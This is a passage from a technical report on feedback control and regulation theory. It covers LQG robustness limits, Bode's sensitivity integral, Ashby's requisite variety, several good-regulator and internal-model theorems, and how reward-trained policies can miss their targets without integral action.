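Here w is a random disturbance, v is sensor noise and m is the true strength of the machine that carries out the action. The controller's model assumes that m is 1. Let q be the weight on (x₁ + x₂)² relative to the weight on u², and let σ be the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal feedback gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal gain of the estimator is g = 2 + √(4 + σ). For the loop to be stable, 1 + (1 − m)fg must be positive, so

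m < 1 + 1/(fg)

With q = σ = 5, both gains are 5 and the loop is stable only if m is below 1.04. It is unstable if the machine is 5% stronger than the model assumes, or about 9% weaker. With full measurement, the same feedback gain would keep the loop stable for any m above 0.4.

The difference comes from the estimator, which predicts the effect of each action by assuming that m is 1. When m has another value, the estimates are wrong in a way that depends on the controller's own actions, and its next actions depend on those estimates. Increasing q and σ makes the loop less tolerant of this error. When both are 60, the most excess strength the loop can tolerate in the machine is below 1%, and larger values bring that limit as close to zero as one likes. Doyle noted that engineers had often made such changes hoping to make a design less sensitive.

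The counterexample rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. MIT OpenCourseWare's *16.31 Feedback Control Systems* (2010) gives the more familiar example of a cart balancing an inverted pendulum. An LQG design for it has a phase margin under half a degree and a gain margin of 0.07 decibels, so a gain error of less than 1% can destabilise it. The lecture calls this an extreme example and advises designers to spend the time the automatic method saves on checking the margins.

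A controller can thus be optimal for a model without being robust to errors in it. The LQG calculation ranks controllers only by their performance in the model. A controller that does slightly worse there but tolerates a 30% error in m ranks lower, because the objective doesn't include tolerance. A designer who wants robustness has to add it to the objective or test the controller on altered environments.

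### Bode's integral

Even with a perfect model, a controller can't suppress every disturbance. The *sensitivity* at a given frequency is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. For a constant disturbance in the sunlit room with K = 4, feedback cuts the error from 5 degrees to 1, so the sensitivity is 0.2. A sensitivity above 1 means that feedback makes the effect larger.

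With instant and perfect readings, the sensitivity of that loop is below 1 at every frequency. Now give the room a thermometer that takes about six minutes to respond to a change (a lag of 0.1 hours). Sunlight that varies as clouds pass becomes a problem:

| K | Sensitivity to a constant disturbance | Highest sensitivity | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.18 | one cycle every 39 minutes |
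| 9 | 0.10 | 1.35 | one cycle every 31 minutes |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3.06 | one cycle every 12 minutes |

A gain of 99 almost eliminates the effect of steady sunlight, but it triples the effect of clouds that pass every 12 minutes.

In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, an engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, discovered a general rule for systems that are stable without feedback. Freudenberg and Looze extended it to unstable systems in the 1980s. Write S(ω) for the sensitivity at frequency ω and ln for the natural logarithm. If the closed loop is stable, then

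∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes)

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. An *unstable mode* is a pattern of deviation that grows by itself when the loop is open. (If it oscillates as it grows, only the rate of growth counts.) If there are no unstable modes, the integral is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas must be equal. Halving the effect of disturbances over a band of frequencies means doubling it over another band of the same width, or raising it by about 7% over a band ten times as wide.

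Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) set out the conditions for the rule in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*. The loop must be linear, with one measurement and one action, and its response must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². The rule doesn't apply to the room with a perfect thermometer because its response falls off only as 1/ω, and Seron and colleagues use the same kind of loop as their exception. The rule does apply with the slow thermometer, and it would with any pure time delay, however short. Chen observes in *Principles of feedback design* that practical mechanical systems have small gains at high frequencies. A motor, for example, takes a force as input and produces a position or a speed.

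The rule matters in practice because, as Stein (2003) argues, hardware prevents a designer from spreading the harm thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Spreading it that thinly would require the loop to respond very precisely at high frequencies, but real sensors, motors and structures behave predictably only up to some limit. Stein calls that limit the available bandwidth, and the harm has to fit below it.

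Balancing a stick on a hand shows the effect of instability. A stick of length L with all its mass at the top falls away from the vertical at a growth rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein takes the available bandwidth of a human balancer to be about 2 cycles per second. By Bode's rule, the sensitivity across that range can then be held no lower than about 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At such high sensitivities, small imperfections in the balancer's movements make the loop unstable.

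The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem. At some speeds it had an unstable mode with a growth rate of 6 per second, about the same as that of a balanced stick one foot long. Its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. From these figures and the required performance, Stein calculates that the peak sensitivity had to be at least about 1.75, which was too high to allow the 45° phase margin that the military specification required. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption.

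The trade-off also affects stable systems. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, in *What's New is What's Old*, calculated it for the controller of a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite. They compared a slow version, at half the design bandwidth, with a fast one at 1.5 times that bandwidth. The fast version suppressed slow friction disturbances better, but its peak sensitivity was 3.29 instead of 1.34 and its phase margin was 26° instead of 61°. They conclude that for many satellites the steadiest pointing comes from a controller much slower than the fastest one the usual stability margins allow.

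These limits apply whatever the algorithm, but changing the hardware can sometimes remove them. Seron and colleagues discuss estimating the angle of an inverted pendulum from the position of its cart. Their formulas predict that any such estimator must have a peak sensitivity of at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100, so they recommend measuring the angle directly.

### Where linearity matters

The formula d/(1 + K), the limits on k, the LQR guarantee and Bode's integral all assume a linear loop. Real machines stop being linear at full power. If the machine in the sunlit room can cool by at most 3 degrees per hour, the error can't settle below 2 degrees, however high the gain.

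The consequences are more serious when the environment is unstable. Suppose the error x changes at a rate of x + u, where the control action u is limited to between −3 and 3. In a linear analysis, which ignores that limit, u = −4x is stable from any starting point. But if the error starts above 3 or below −3, even the strongest control action can't stop it from growing, so the basin of attraction runs only from −3 to 3. Stein stresses that every unstable system with limited actions has a bounded region of this kind. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft, crashed on landing in 1989, and Stein cites media reports that blamed its controller's behavior when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

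Policies built from neural networks are usually nonlinear as well. If a policy responds smoothly near its target, engineers can approximate it there with a linear controller and calculate its margins for small disturbances, but those margins may not hold for large ones. The argument for integral action still applies to nonlinear loops that settle, which is one reason to add an accumulated error term to a trained policy.

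### The law of requisite variety

Regulation can also be analysed without equations of motion. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats it as a game played on a table. Each row is a possible disturbance, each column is a possible response and each cell gives the outcome. The disturbance comes first, and the regulator then picks a response with full knowledge of it. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

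Suppose that there are 10 disturbances and 5 responses. A given outcome appears at most once in each of the 5 columns, so the regulator can produce it for at most 5 of the disturbances. The other 5 must lead to something else, leaving at least 2 outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

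variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Ashby sums up the *law of requisite variety* as "only variety can destroy variety", where the *variety* of a set is the logarithm of its size.

For example, suppose a disturbance pushes a variable up by any whole number from 0 to 9, and the regulator can pull it down by any whole number from 0 to 4. The regulator can cancel disturbances of 0 to 4 and reduce all the others to 5, which leaves two outcomes, 0 and 5. If it instead pulls down by 4 whenever the disturbance is 5 or more, the outcomes are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. There are more of them, but they are closer on average to the target of 0. The law sets a minimum number of different outcomes but doesn't limit how far they are from the target.

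The bound also depends on the assumption that no outcome repeats within a column. If each outcome can appear twice in a column, one outcome can cover all 10 disturbances, and the lower limit falls to 1. Ashby's examples of passive protection include a tortoise's shell, which reduces many different blows to the same negligible effect. Thick walls do something similar for a room. Having enough responses is necessary for perfect regulation but not sufficient, because the table may not contain the target outcome in every row.

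A thermostat with only two settings can cope with countless kinds of weather without breaking the law of requisite variety, because its response to a day's weather is a sequence of settings. If it can switch once a minute, it has 1,024 possible sequences in ten minutes. To choose well among them, it must also receive information that distinguishes one disturbance from another. Ashby shows that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can carry as a communication channel.

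## Proofs about whether a good regulator needs a model

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve with a given range of responses, but it doesn't specify what the regulator must contain. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who designs a good regulator has to build a model of the system, and that the brain, which regulates its owner's survival, must therefore model its environment. Their proof establishes much less. Later theorems have firmer proofs, but they apply under different conditions, and each defines "model" differently.

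### The good regulator theorem

The setting resembles Ashby's table, except that the rows are states of the system and each has a known probability. Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes:

H = −(sum of p log₂ p over all outcomes)

Here p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied.

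Suppose half of days are cold and half are mild. On a cold day, high heat brings a room to 65°F and medium heat brings it to 60°F. On a mild day, low heat brings it to 65°F. A regulator always uses low heat on mild days, but on cold days it uses high or medium heat at random, with equal probability. The room ends up at 65°F on three-quarters of days and at 60°F on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator stops using medium heat, the entropy falls to zero.

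The general proof works the same way. If a regulator mixes two actions that lead from the same state to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby treat this randomness as needless complexity. Removing it leaves exactly one action for each state, such as high heat for cold days and low heat for mild ones.

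In this theorem, a regulator is a "model" if the system's state determines the regulator's action. In the abstract, Conant and Ashby call the regulator "isomorphic" with the system, which would ordinarily mean a different action for each state, but their proof allows the same action for every state. They also point out that some optimal regulators are not models even in this weaker sense, because they contain needless randomness.

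Low entropy also doesn't mean good outcomes. A regulator that left the room at 40°F every day would produce outcomes with zero entropy. A commenter on a later essay, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, made this point and added that a room thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything".

The theorem fits thermostats badly for another reason, which is that its proof assumes the regulator fully knows the system's state, whereas a thermostat reacts only after the temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby considered reacting to errors a primitive method. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain raises heat production once the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin usually detect cold air first, so the cow responds before its blood temperature falls.

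The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck in the paper, which uses notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He instead proved what he guessed was its core. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen. A regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system.

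### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first removed the assumption of perfect knowledge. Suppose the regulator receives data X, which leaves it uncertain about the system's state, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If two values of X imply the same probabilities for the system's states, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, so a regulator without needless complexity will take the same action. Its action therefore depends only on those probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same result for entropy and emphasises that it concerns behaviour, not internal structure, so a lookup table from data to actions would satisfy it.

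To reach a conclusion about internal structure, Wentworth added a memory. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and later receives a second input, Y, which determines the task. It then has to act using only M and Y. Four conditions must hold:

- The regulator acts optimally.
- The data arrive in two stages, so it has to store something from the first.
- It stores as little information as optimal action allows.
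- The possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best action differs in at least one task.

Suppose an evening weather reading can take four values. Readings A and B both mean a 10% chance of frost, C means 40% and D means 80%. If the only task is to drain an outdoor pipe when the chance is above 50%, the memory only needs to distinguish D from the other readings. If the morning instruction might instead be to bring in plants when the chance is above 25%, the memory also needs to distinguish C from A and B. No task requires it to distinguish A from B, because they imply the same chance of frost.

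In the general proof, M is the smallest memory that lets the regulator act optimally in every task. It must distinguish two values of X if they give different probabilities for the system's states, because some task then requires different actions. It doesn't distinguish values that give the same probabilities, because no task requires it to. M therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given X, although the regulator may encode them in any form.

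This is a model in a much stronger sense, but it depends on the variety of tasks. A regulator that only has to drain the pipe can manage with a single bit. Perfect optimality and the smallest possible memory are also strict requirements, and training a network doesn't guarantee either.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers reached a different result, which they call the *internal model principle*. In the mid-1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved that if a linear system's error settles at exactly zero, and still does so after changes to the environment, the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

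The simplest case is an integrator, the stored term in integral action. In the sunlit room, it cancelled steady sunlight without a sensor for it. A controller without memory whose action varies smoothly with the error has only one action for an error of zero, so it can exactly cancel only one strength of sunlight. To cancel any strength, the controller needs a stored quantity that can stay at any level while the error is zero and changes otherwise. The stored term counts as a copy because, when the error is zero, it obeys the same equation as constant sunlight, "rate of change = 0".

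Other disturbances require other copies. Suppose that day and night push the room's temperature up and down by as much as 5 degrees per hour, in a smooth 24-hour cycle. The controller now has to produce a 24-hour cycle of heating and cooling while the error is zero. An oscillator with two stored terms, v and w, can do this:

u = −4x − w
rate of change of w = 4x − ω²v
rate of change of v = w

Here x is the error and u the control action, as before. When x is zero, v and w go on swinging with a period of 2π/ω hours. If ω is zero, w is an ordinary integrator. The choice of period determines how much error remains:

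| Addition to proportional control with K = 4 | Remaining error, in degrees either way |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 |
| integrator (ω = 0) | 0.32 |
| oscillator with a 12-hour period | 0.68 |
| oscillator with a 25-hour period | 0.03 |
| oscillator with a 24-hour period | 0 |

The controller needs a copy of the disturbance's cycle but not of the room, and its equations contain nothing about the walls or the volume of air. The internal model principle is therefore not a stronger version of the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper that a regulator models the system it regulates.

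The principle would be false without the condition about surviving changes. If sunlight warmed a room by 5 degrees per hour, a controller with a light sensor and no memory could cancel the effect by cooling at the same rate. But if the machine delivered only 90% of the intended cooling, the room would settle half a degree too warm. Francis and Wonham require the error to reach zero even after the environment changes, and this controller fails that test. A perfectly insulated room also shows the need for an extra condition, since sunlight doesn't affect its temperature even without a controller.

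Sontag replaces this robustness condition with the requirement that a sudden change in the disturbance must show up in the output. This excludes the insulated room and the perfectly tuned light sensor. The proof for linear systems is short. A system whose output returns to zero under every constant input must block constant signals. By algebra, any system that blocks constants but lets some other signals through is equivalent to a feedback loop with an integrator in its return path. The nonlinear version also requires two technical conditions and disturbances that keep returning close to their earlier values.

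### An integrator in bacteria

Sontag's version doesn't require dividing the system into a controller and an environment beforehand. That makes it useful in biology, where the boundary is often unclear. Sontag's example is chemotaxis in *E. coli*, the bacterium's movement in response to chemicals around it. When the concentration of a chemical jumps and stays at its new level, the activity of the enzymes controlling the bacterium's motors changes and then returns to its earlier value.

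Sontag examines an existing model of this process. It tracks receptors on the bacterium that have bound the chemical and receptors that have not, and both kinds contribute to the activity. If B is the total concentration of receptors in the model, A the activity and A₀ its normal level, then

rate of change of B = A₀ − A

B therefore accumulates the error, as the stored term does in integral action. B stops changing only when the activity returns to A₀, whatever the concentration of the chemical.

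With one choice of constants, A is twice the unbound receptors plus the bound ones, and A₀ is 6. At a chemical concentration of 1, the model settles with 2 units of unbound receptors and 2 of bound ones, so B is 4 and A is 6. If the concentration jumps to 6, the chemical binds to more receptors and A falls. B then rises to 5, with 1 unit of unbound receptors and 4 of bound ones, which brings A back to 6.

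Sontag notes that nobody needs the theorem in this example, because the integrator is visible in the equations. The theorem is more useful when biologists have observed the adaptation but don't know the mechanism. They can then, in principle, reject proposed mechanisms that meet the theorem's conditions but contain no integrator.

B is called a model, but it only settles at a level that depends on the present concentration of the chemical and doesn't forecast the next change. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" far too loosely to be evidence that agents need one. Thobani says a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

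### How exact the copy has to be

The 25-hour oscillator illustrates the practical problem of calibration. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, stress that exact regulation requires an exact internal model, which someone has to calibrate. An integrator has no period to calibrate, which they suggest helps explain its success in industry. For more complicated disturbances, the right calibration may not exist. A connection between two nerve cells, for example, varies too much for any fixed set of numbers to describe it exactly.

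A controller can adjust the numbers in its model while it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues argue that this tends to make it less robust. The alternative is to accept the small error that a small mismatch in the model causes. A higher gain reduces this error further but brings its own risks.

They propose relaxing the task by regulating events instead of whole trajectories. An event might be a spike in a nerve cell's voltage or the moment when a pendulum passes its lowest point. In a 1995 experiment, Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same nerve cell 25 times with a constant current. The first few spikes came at the same times in every trial, but the later ones drifted apart. When they repeated the same irregular current instead, the spikes came at nearly the same times in all 25 trials. The timing of events can thus be reliable even when the cell's condition varies from trial to trial.

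A regulator of events would have to match only the times at which the events occur, so its internal model could be less exact. But Sepulchre and colleagues offer examples and simulations, not a theorem, and write that no theory of event regulation exists yet. It is still unknown how much calibration such a regulator would need.

### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Most of these results require a regulator to be optimal or exact. Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci looked for a theorem that covers every regulator, including crude ones. They began with a version of the internal model principle for systems that move between separate states in steps. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines one system as a model of another if its states are a simplified version of the other's and stay matched as both move forward. For example,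 a controller that alternates between states A and B models a disturbance that cycles through levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. State A matches levels 1 and 3, and state B matches levels 2 and 4.

Baltieri and colleagues found one of the principle's usual assumptions hard to motivate. Their version also requires the controller to observe the full state of the machinery it controls. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops these assumptions and uses a different kind of model.

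They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent (the controller, in this report's terms) has a state c, and the environment has a state y. At each step, three things happen:

a = r(c)
(y′, s) = e(y, a)
c′ = g(c, s)

The controller's state determines its action a. The action and the environment's state together determine the environment's next state y′ and a sensor reading s. The reading then changes the controller's state to c′, and none of these steps is random.

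An observer next chooses a *good set*, the combinations of controller state and environment state that count as success. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that the coupled system never leaves once inside. The controller is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

Virgo and colleagues mention a thermostat whose good set is every state with a temperature between 19 and 25°C. Suppose temperatures are whole numbers, and the room warms by 1 degree per step with the heater on and cools by 1 degree per step with it off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 or below, "hot" at 24 or above and "middle" in between. A cold reading turns the heater on, a hot reading turns it off and a middle reading leaves it as it was.

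The good set contains 14 combinations, since the heater can be on or off at each of seven temperatures. Two of them lead straight out of it, because the room goes to 26 if the heater is on at 25 and to 18 if the heater is off at 19. The other 12 never lead outside the good set, so they form the largest regulating set. They are "on" at temperatures from 19 to 24 and "off" at temperatures from 20 to 25.

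The observer can now read beliefs off this set. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is between 19 and 24. When it is off, the belief is "between 20 and 25". These beliefs are consistent if they change as a careful reasoner's would after each reading, except that the reasoner may forget some details:

| Heater and belief before | Reading | What a reasoner could conclude | Heater and belief after |
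|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19–24 | cold | 20 | on, 19–24 |
| on, 19–24 | middle | 21–23 | on, 19–24 |
| on, 19–24 | hot | 24–25 | off, 20–25 |
| off, 20–25 | cold | 19–20 | on, 19–24 |
| off, 20–25 | middle | 21–23 | off, 20–25 |
| off, 20–25 | hot | 24 | off, 20–25 |

In every row, the final belief includes all the temperatures the reasoner could conclude. It is often vaguer than the reasoner's conclusion but never wrong. It also lies within 19 to 25, so according to the beliefs ascribed to it, the thermostat is always meeting its goal.

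Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can ascribe to every good regulator consistent beliefs about the environment under which the goal is always met. The belief ascribed to a controller state is the list of environment states that appear with it in the regulating set. Every combination in that set leads to another combination in the set, which is exactly the condition for the beliefs to update consistently. They also prove the converse, that a controller is a good regulator if an observer can ascribe such beliefs about the real environment to it.

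The theorem covers so many systems because its model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its ascribed belief is always that the door is in one of the acceptable positions and will stay in one. The house with the jammed gas valve also qualifies on a day when its temperature happens to settle at 22°C, because the definition requires recovery from a disturbance only if the observer has included the disturbance in the environment's state. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs narrow with each clue. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop, since its two beliefs differ by only one degree at each end.

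Virgo and colleagues argue that the observer supplies the model, an approach related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, which states count as good and which regulating set to use. For example, if the thermostat starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, it repeats a cycle of eight combinations, which also form a regulating set. An observer who chooses this smaller set ascribes more precise beliefs to the same thermostat, "20 to 23" when the heater is on and "21 to 24" when it is off.

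The observer can't ascribe just any beliefs. For example, someone might claim that the thermostat believes "19 to 22" whenever the heater is on. One step later, the temperature could be 23, and the sensor would read "middle". The heater would stay on, so the ascribed belief would exclude 23, which the reasoner has to consider possible. The system's dynamics determine which beliefs are consistent, but they don't single out one set as true.

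### The algorithmic regulator

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, defines a model by the information that a regulator shares with its environment. The *complexity* of a record, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A temperature log that reads 65 all month has low complexity, while a log that follows the weather has high complexity. Ruffini compares a log made with the regulator on and one made with it off:

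Δ = K(log with regulator off) − K(log with regulator on)

The regulator counts as good if Δ is positive. Now let W be the shortest program that simulates the environment and R the shortest program for the regulator. Their shared information, M, is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

In Ruffini's sense, the regulator contains a model if M is positive. An on/off thermostat meets this condition because its rule reflects facts about the house, for example that heating raises the temperature and that the room warms gradually. It does so even though it lacks the integrator that the internal model principle requires for exact regulation.

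The main theorem assumes that a program is half as probable for every extra bit of length. Given the log made with the regulator on, the probability that a particular pair of programs produced it is at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 20 bits and a pair shares only 5, the limit is C divided by 32,768. Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes a small M very unlikely.

That conclusion doesn't always follow, because M can't be much larger than the length of the regulator's program. Suppose a thermostat with a 100-bit rule keeps a coarse thermometer at the same reading through a month of changeable weather. Δ could then be thousands of bits, while M is at most about 100. The bound still holds, but it makes every pair with so short a regulator improbable, including the true one, so it can't show that this thermostat shares thousands of bits with the house.

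Like entropy, Ruffini's measure can't show whether a room is at the right temperature, because a room that stays at 40°F produces as simple a log as one that stays at 65°F. No program can compute K exactly, so researchers have to estimate Δ with compression software such as gzip.

### Recovering a model from a policy with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result closer to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. Its model is a table of *transition probabilities*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and is enough to simulate the environment. The paper proves that one can work out an approximate version of this table from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent alone.

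The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state, and its policy takes a goal as an additional input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

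The agent can be less than optimal, but for every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues call this bounded regret.

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. In a simplified example, a furnace ignites with an unknown probability p at each attempt, and the agent first presses one of two buttons. With button A, it succeeds if the furnace then ignites at most k times in 100 attempts, and with button B, it succeeds if the furnace ignites more than k times. If p is 0.9, B is the better choice for every k up to 89, and A is better from 90 upwards. An observer can therefore estimate p by giving the agent this goal for each value of k and noting where its choice changes, without testing the furnace.

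Mistakes blur the estimate only slightly. Even an agent that is allowed to have half the best possible chance of success must press B for every k up to 88 and A from 91 upwards. In general, the error in an estimated probability p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit is about 0.14 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.045 for goals of up to 101 steps. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore encode more accurate information about their environment.

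Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became capable of longer goals.

The theorem depends on goals that take more than one step to reach. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach each goal in the next step, nobody can recover any information about the transition probabilities from its policy, even if the policy is optimal. The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of their environment. It shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

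The result doesn't apply to a regulator with one fixed target, because nobody can give it the other goals. For example, a thermostat might control a house that warms by a degree every minute or one that warms by a degree every five minutes. The same on/off rule can hold both houses near 65°F, so nobody can tell from the rule which house it controls. Adding a dial doesn't help, since the same rule works in both houses at every setting. A controller with a fixed target might still contain a detailed model, but doing that one task well doesn't prove that it does.

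Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) that concerns coping with many environments rather than pursuing many goals. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The theorem might apply to a regulator with a single target if the regulator kept working after someone rebuilt the heater, the furnace and the house in many different ways.

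### What the theorems establish together

The results differ most in what they require of the regulator, and an ordinary on/off thermostat makes the differences clear:

| Result | What the regulator must achieve | What "model" means | On/off thermostat with one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | least varied outcomes, with no needless randomness | the system's state determines the action | outside the theorem's setting |
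| Wentworth | optimal action on varied later tasks, with the least memory | the memory matches the probabilities of the system's states | not covered: only one task |
| Internal model principle, including Sontag's version | an error that settles at exactly zero | a part that can generate the disturbance | not covered: its error keeps cycling |
| Virgo and colleagues | staying in the good set | an observer can ascribe consistent beliefs | has a model, though a nearly trivial one |
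| Ruffini | a simpler log than without the regulator | shared information | has a model, of uncertain size |
| Richens and colleagues | limited failure on many long goals | the policy reveals the transition probabilities | not covered: only one goal |

None of these theorems shows that a system must predict its environment to hold one quantity near a target. The results that cover the ordinary thermostat use definitions of "model" weak enough to include a simple switching rule. Stronger conclusions come from requiring more of the system, and the kind of model it needs depends on what is required. Exact regulation requires a copy of the disturbance, while success at many tasks requires information about how the environment behaves.

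A controller can have one of these models without the other. A thermostat with integral action contains a model of constant disturbances, but it encodes little about the house it heats and works in houses that warm at very different rates. A policy without memory might reveal accurate transition probabilities when given many goals, and still leave a steady-state error in a room with unmeasured sunlight.

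The theorems are most useful for predicting what to look for in a trained policy. If the policy can't measure constant disturbances, but its error returns to exactly zero after disturbances of many sizes and still does when the environment changes, it should contain something equivalent to an integrator. If it succeeds at many long goals in a fully observed environment, its choices should reveal how that environment works. Finding out whether it uses this information to plan requires experiments on the network itself.

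## Theory of regulation learned from reward

A designer can obtain a regulator by choosing a reward and letting training find the policy, without calculating the regulator's gain. Whether that policy holds its target depends on the reward, what the policy can observe, and which disturbances occurred during training.

### The Bellman equation and a worked regulator

Let x be the error, and suppose that the action u adds directly to it:

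x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t)

Each step costs x² + u², so the reward is −(x² + u²). Let V(x) be the smallest possible total of all future costs, starting from an error of x and without discounting. The *Bellman equation* splits this total into the cost of one step and the smallest total from wherever that step leads:

V(x) = minimum over u of [x² + u² + V(x + u)]

With rewards, chance and a discount factor γ, the same equation reads

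V(x) = maximum over u of [reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

Doubling the starting error doubles every error and action in the best run, which quadruples the cost. V(x) must therefore equal Px² for some number P. The bracket in the first equation is then smallest when u = −Px/(1 + P), and substituting this action gives

P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1

The positive solution is P = 1.618, so the best action is −0.618x. Each step leaves 38.2% of the error, so an error of 8 shrinks to 3.06, then 1.17, then 0.45. The policy that maximises the reward is a proportional controller, even though the reward does not specify feedback.

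*Policy iteration* finds the same controller by repeated improvement. It calculates the total cost of the current policy, then finds the best action for a single step, assuming the current policy takes over afterwards. Starting from u = −x, which removes the whole error at once, P is 2 and the improved gain is 0.667. The next round gives 1.625 and 0.619, and the one after gives 1.618 and 0.618. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) builds on this method. A learner that doesn't know the equations can instead estimate from trial runs which way to move the gain. For linear problems like this one, following the true slope of the cost leads to the best gain if the first gain already keeps the loop stable.

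### Why an optimal policy can miss its target

Now add a constant disturbance of 1 that was absent from the original problem:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + 1

Under the policy u = −0.618x, the next error is 0.382x + 1, so x settles at 1.618. There the action is −1, which cancels the disturbance. A smaller error would produce too weak an action to cancel it. The penalty is 3.618 per step, of which 2.618 comes from the error. Holding x at 0 would require the same action but reduce the penalty to 1 per step. The policy is optimal for the problem without the disturbance, but not for this one.

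One remedy is to train with the disturbance present. If it is always 1, the best policy is u = −0.618x − 1, which brings x to 0. But this policy has a correction for one particular disturbance built into it, and it misses the target when the disturbance is absent. Another remedy is to let the policy see the accumulated error z, the sum of all past values of x:

| Policy | Settled error, no disturbance | Disturbance of 1 | Disturbance of 2 |
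|---|---|---|---|
| −0.618x | 0 | 1.618 | 3.236 |
| −0.618x − 1 | −1.618 | 0 | 1.618 |
| −0.618x − 0.1z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last policy is slower. With a disturbance of 1, x climbs to about 1.43 before falling and takes 14 steps to drop below 0.1.

A policy with memory can do the same job faster. If it stores its last action and the last error, it can calculate the disturbance as d = x(t) − x(t − 1) − u(t − 1) and then use u = −0.618x − d. This is another form of integral action, so x still returns to 0 if the machine delivers only half the intended action, even though the estimate of d is then wrong.

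Training on varied disturbances doesn't remove the need for memory or accumulated error. If the disturbance is sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, a policy whose only input is x responds the same way at x = 0 in both cases, so it can't hold x there against both. A higher gain reduces the error, but at a gain of 2 or more the loop no longer settles.

*Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) puts an integrator outside the policy network. The network has two outputs for each action, and the action is the first output plus a running total of the second. To prevent windup, the method reduces the total whenever the action exceeds its limit. In simulations this cut the steady-state error by up to 52%, but some error remained. The usual proof that integral action leaves no error assumes that the integrator accumulates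 the error itself, whereas this one accumulates a network output. If that output is zero at an error of 0.1, the total can stop changing there.

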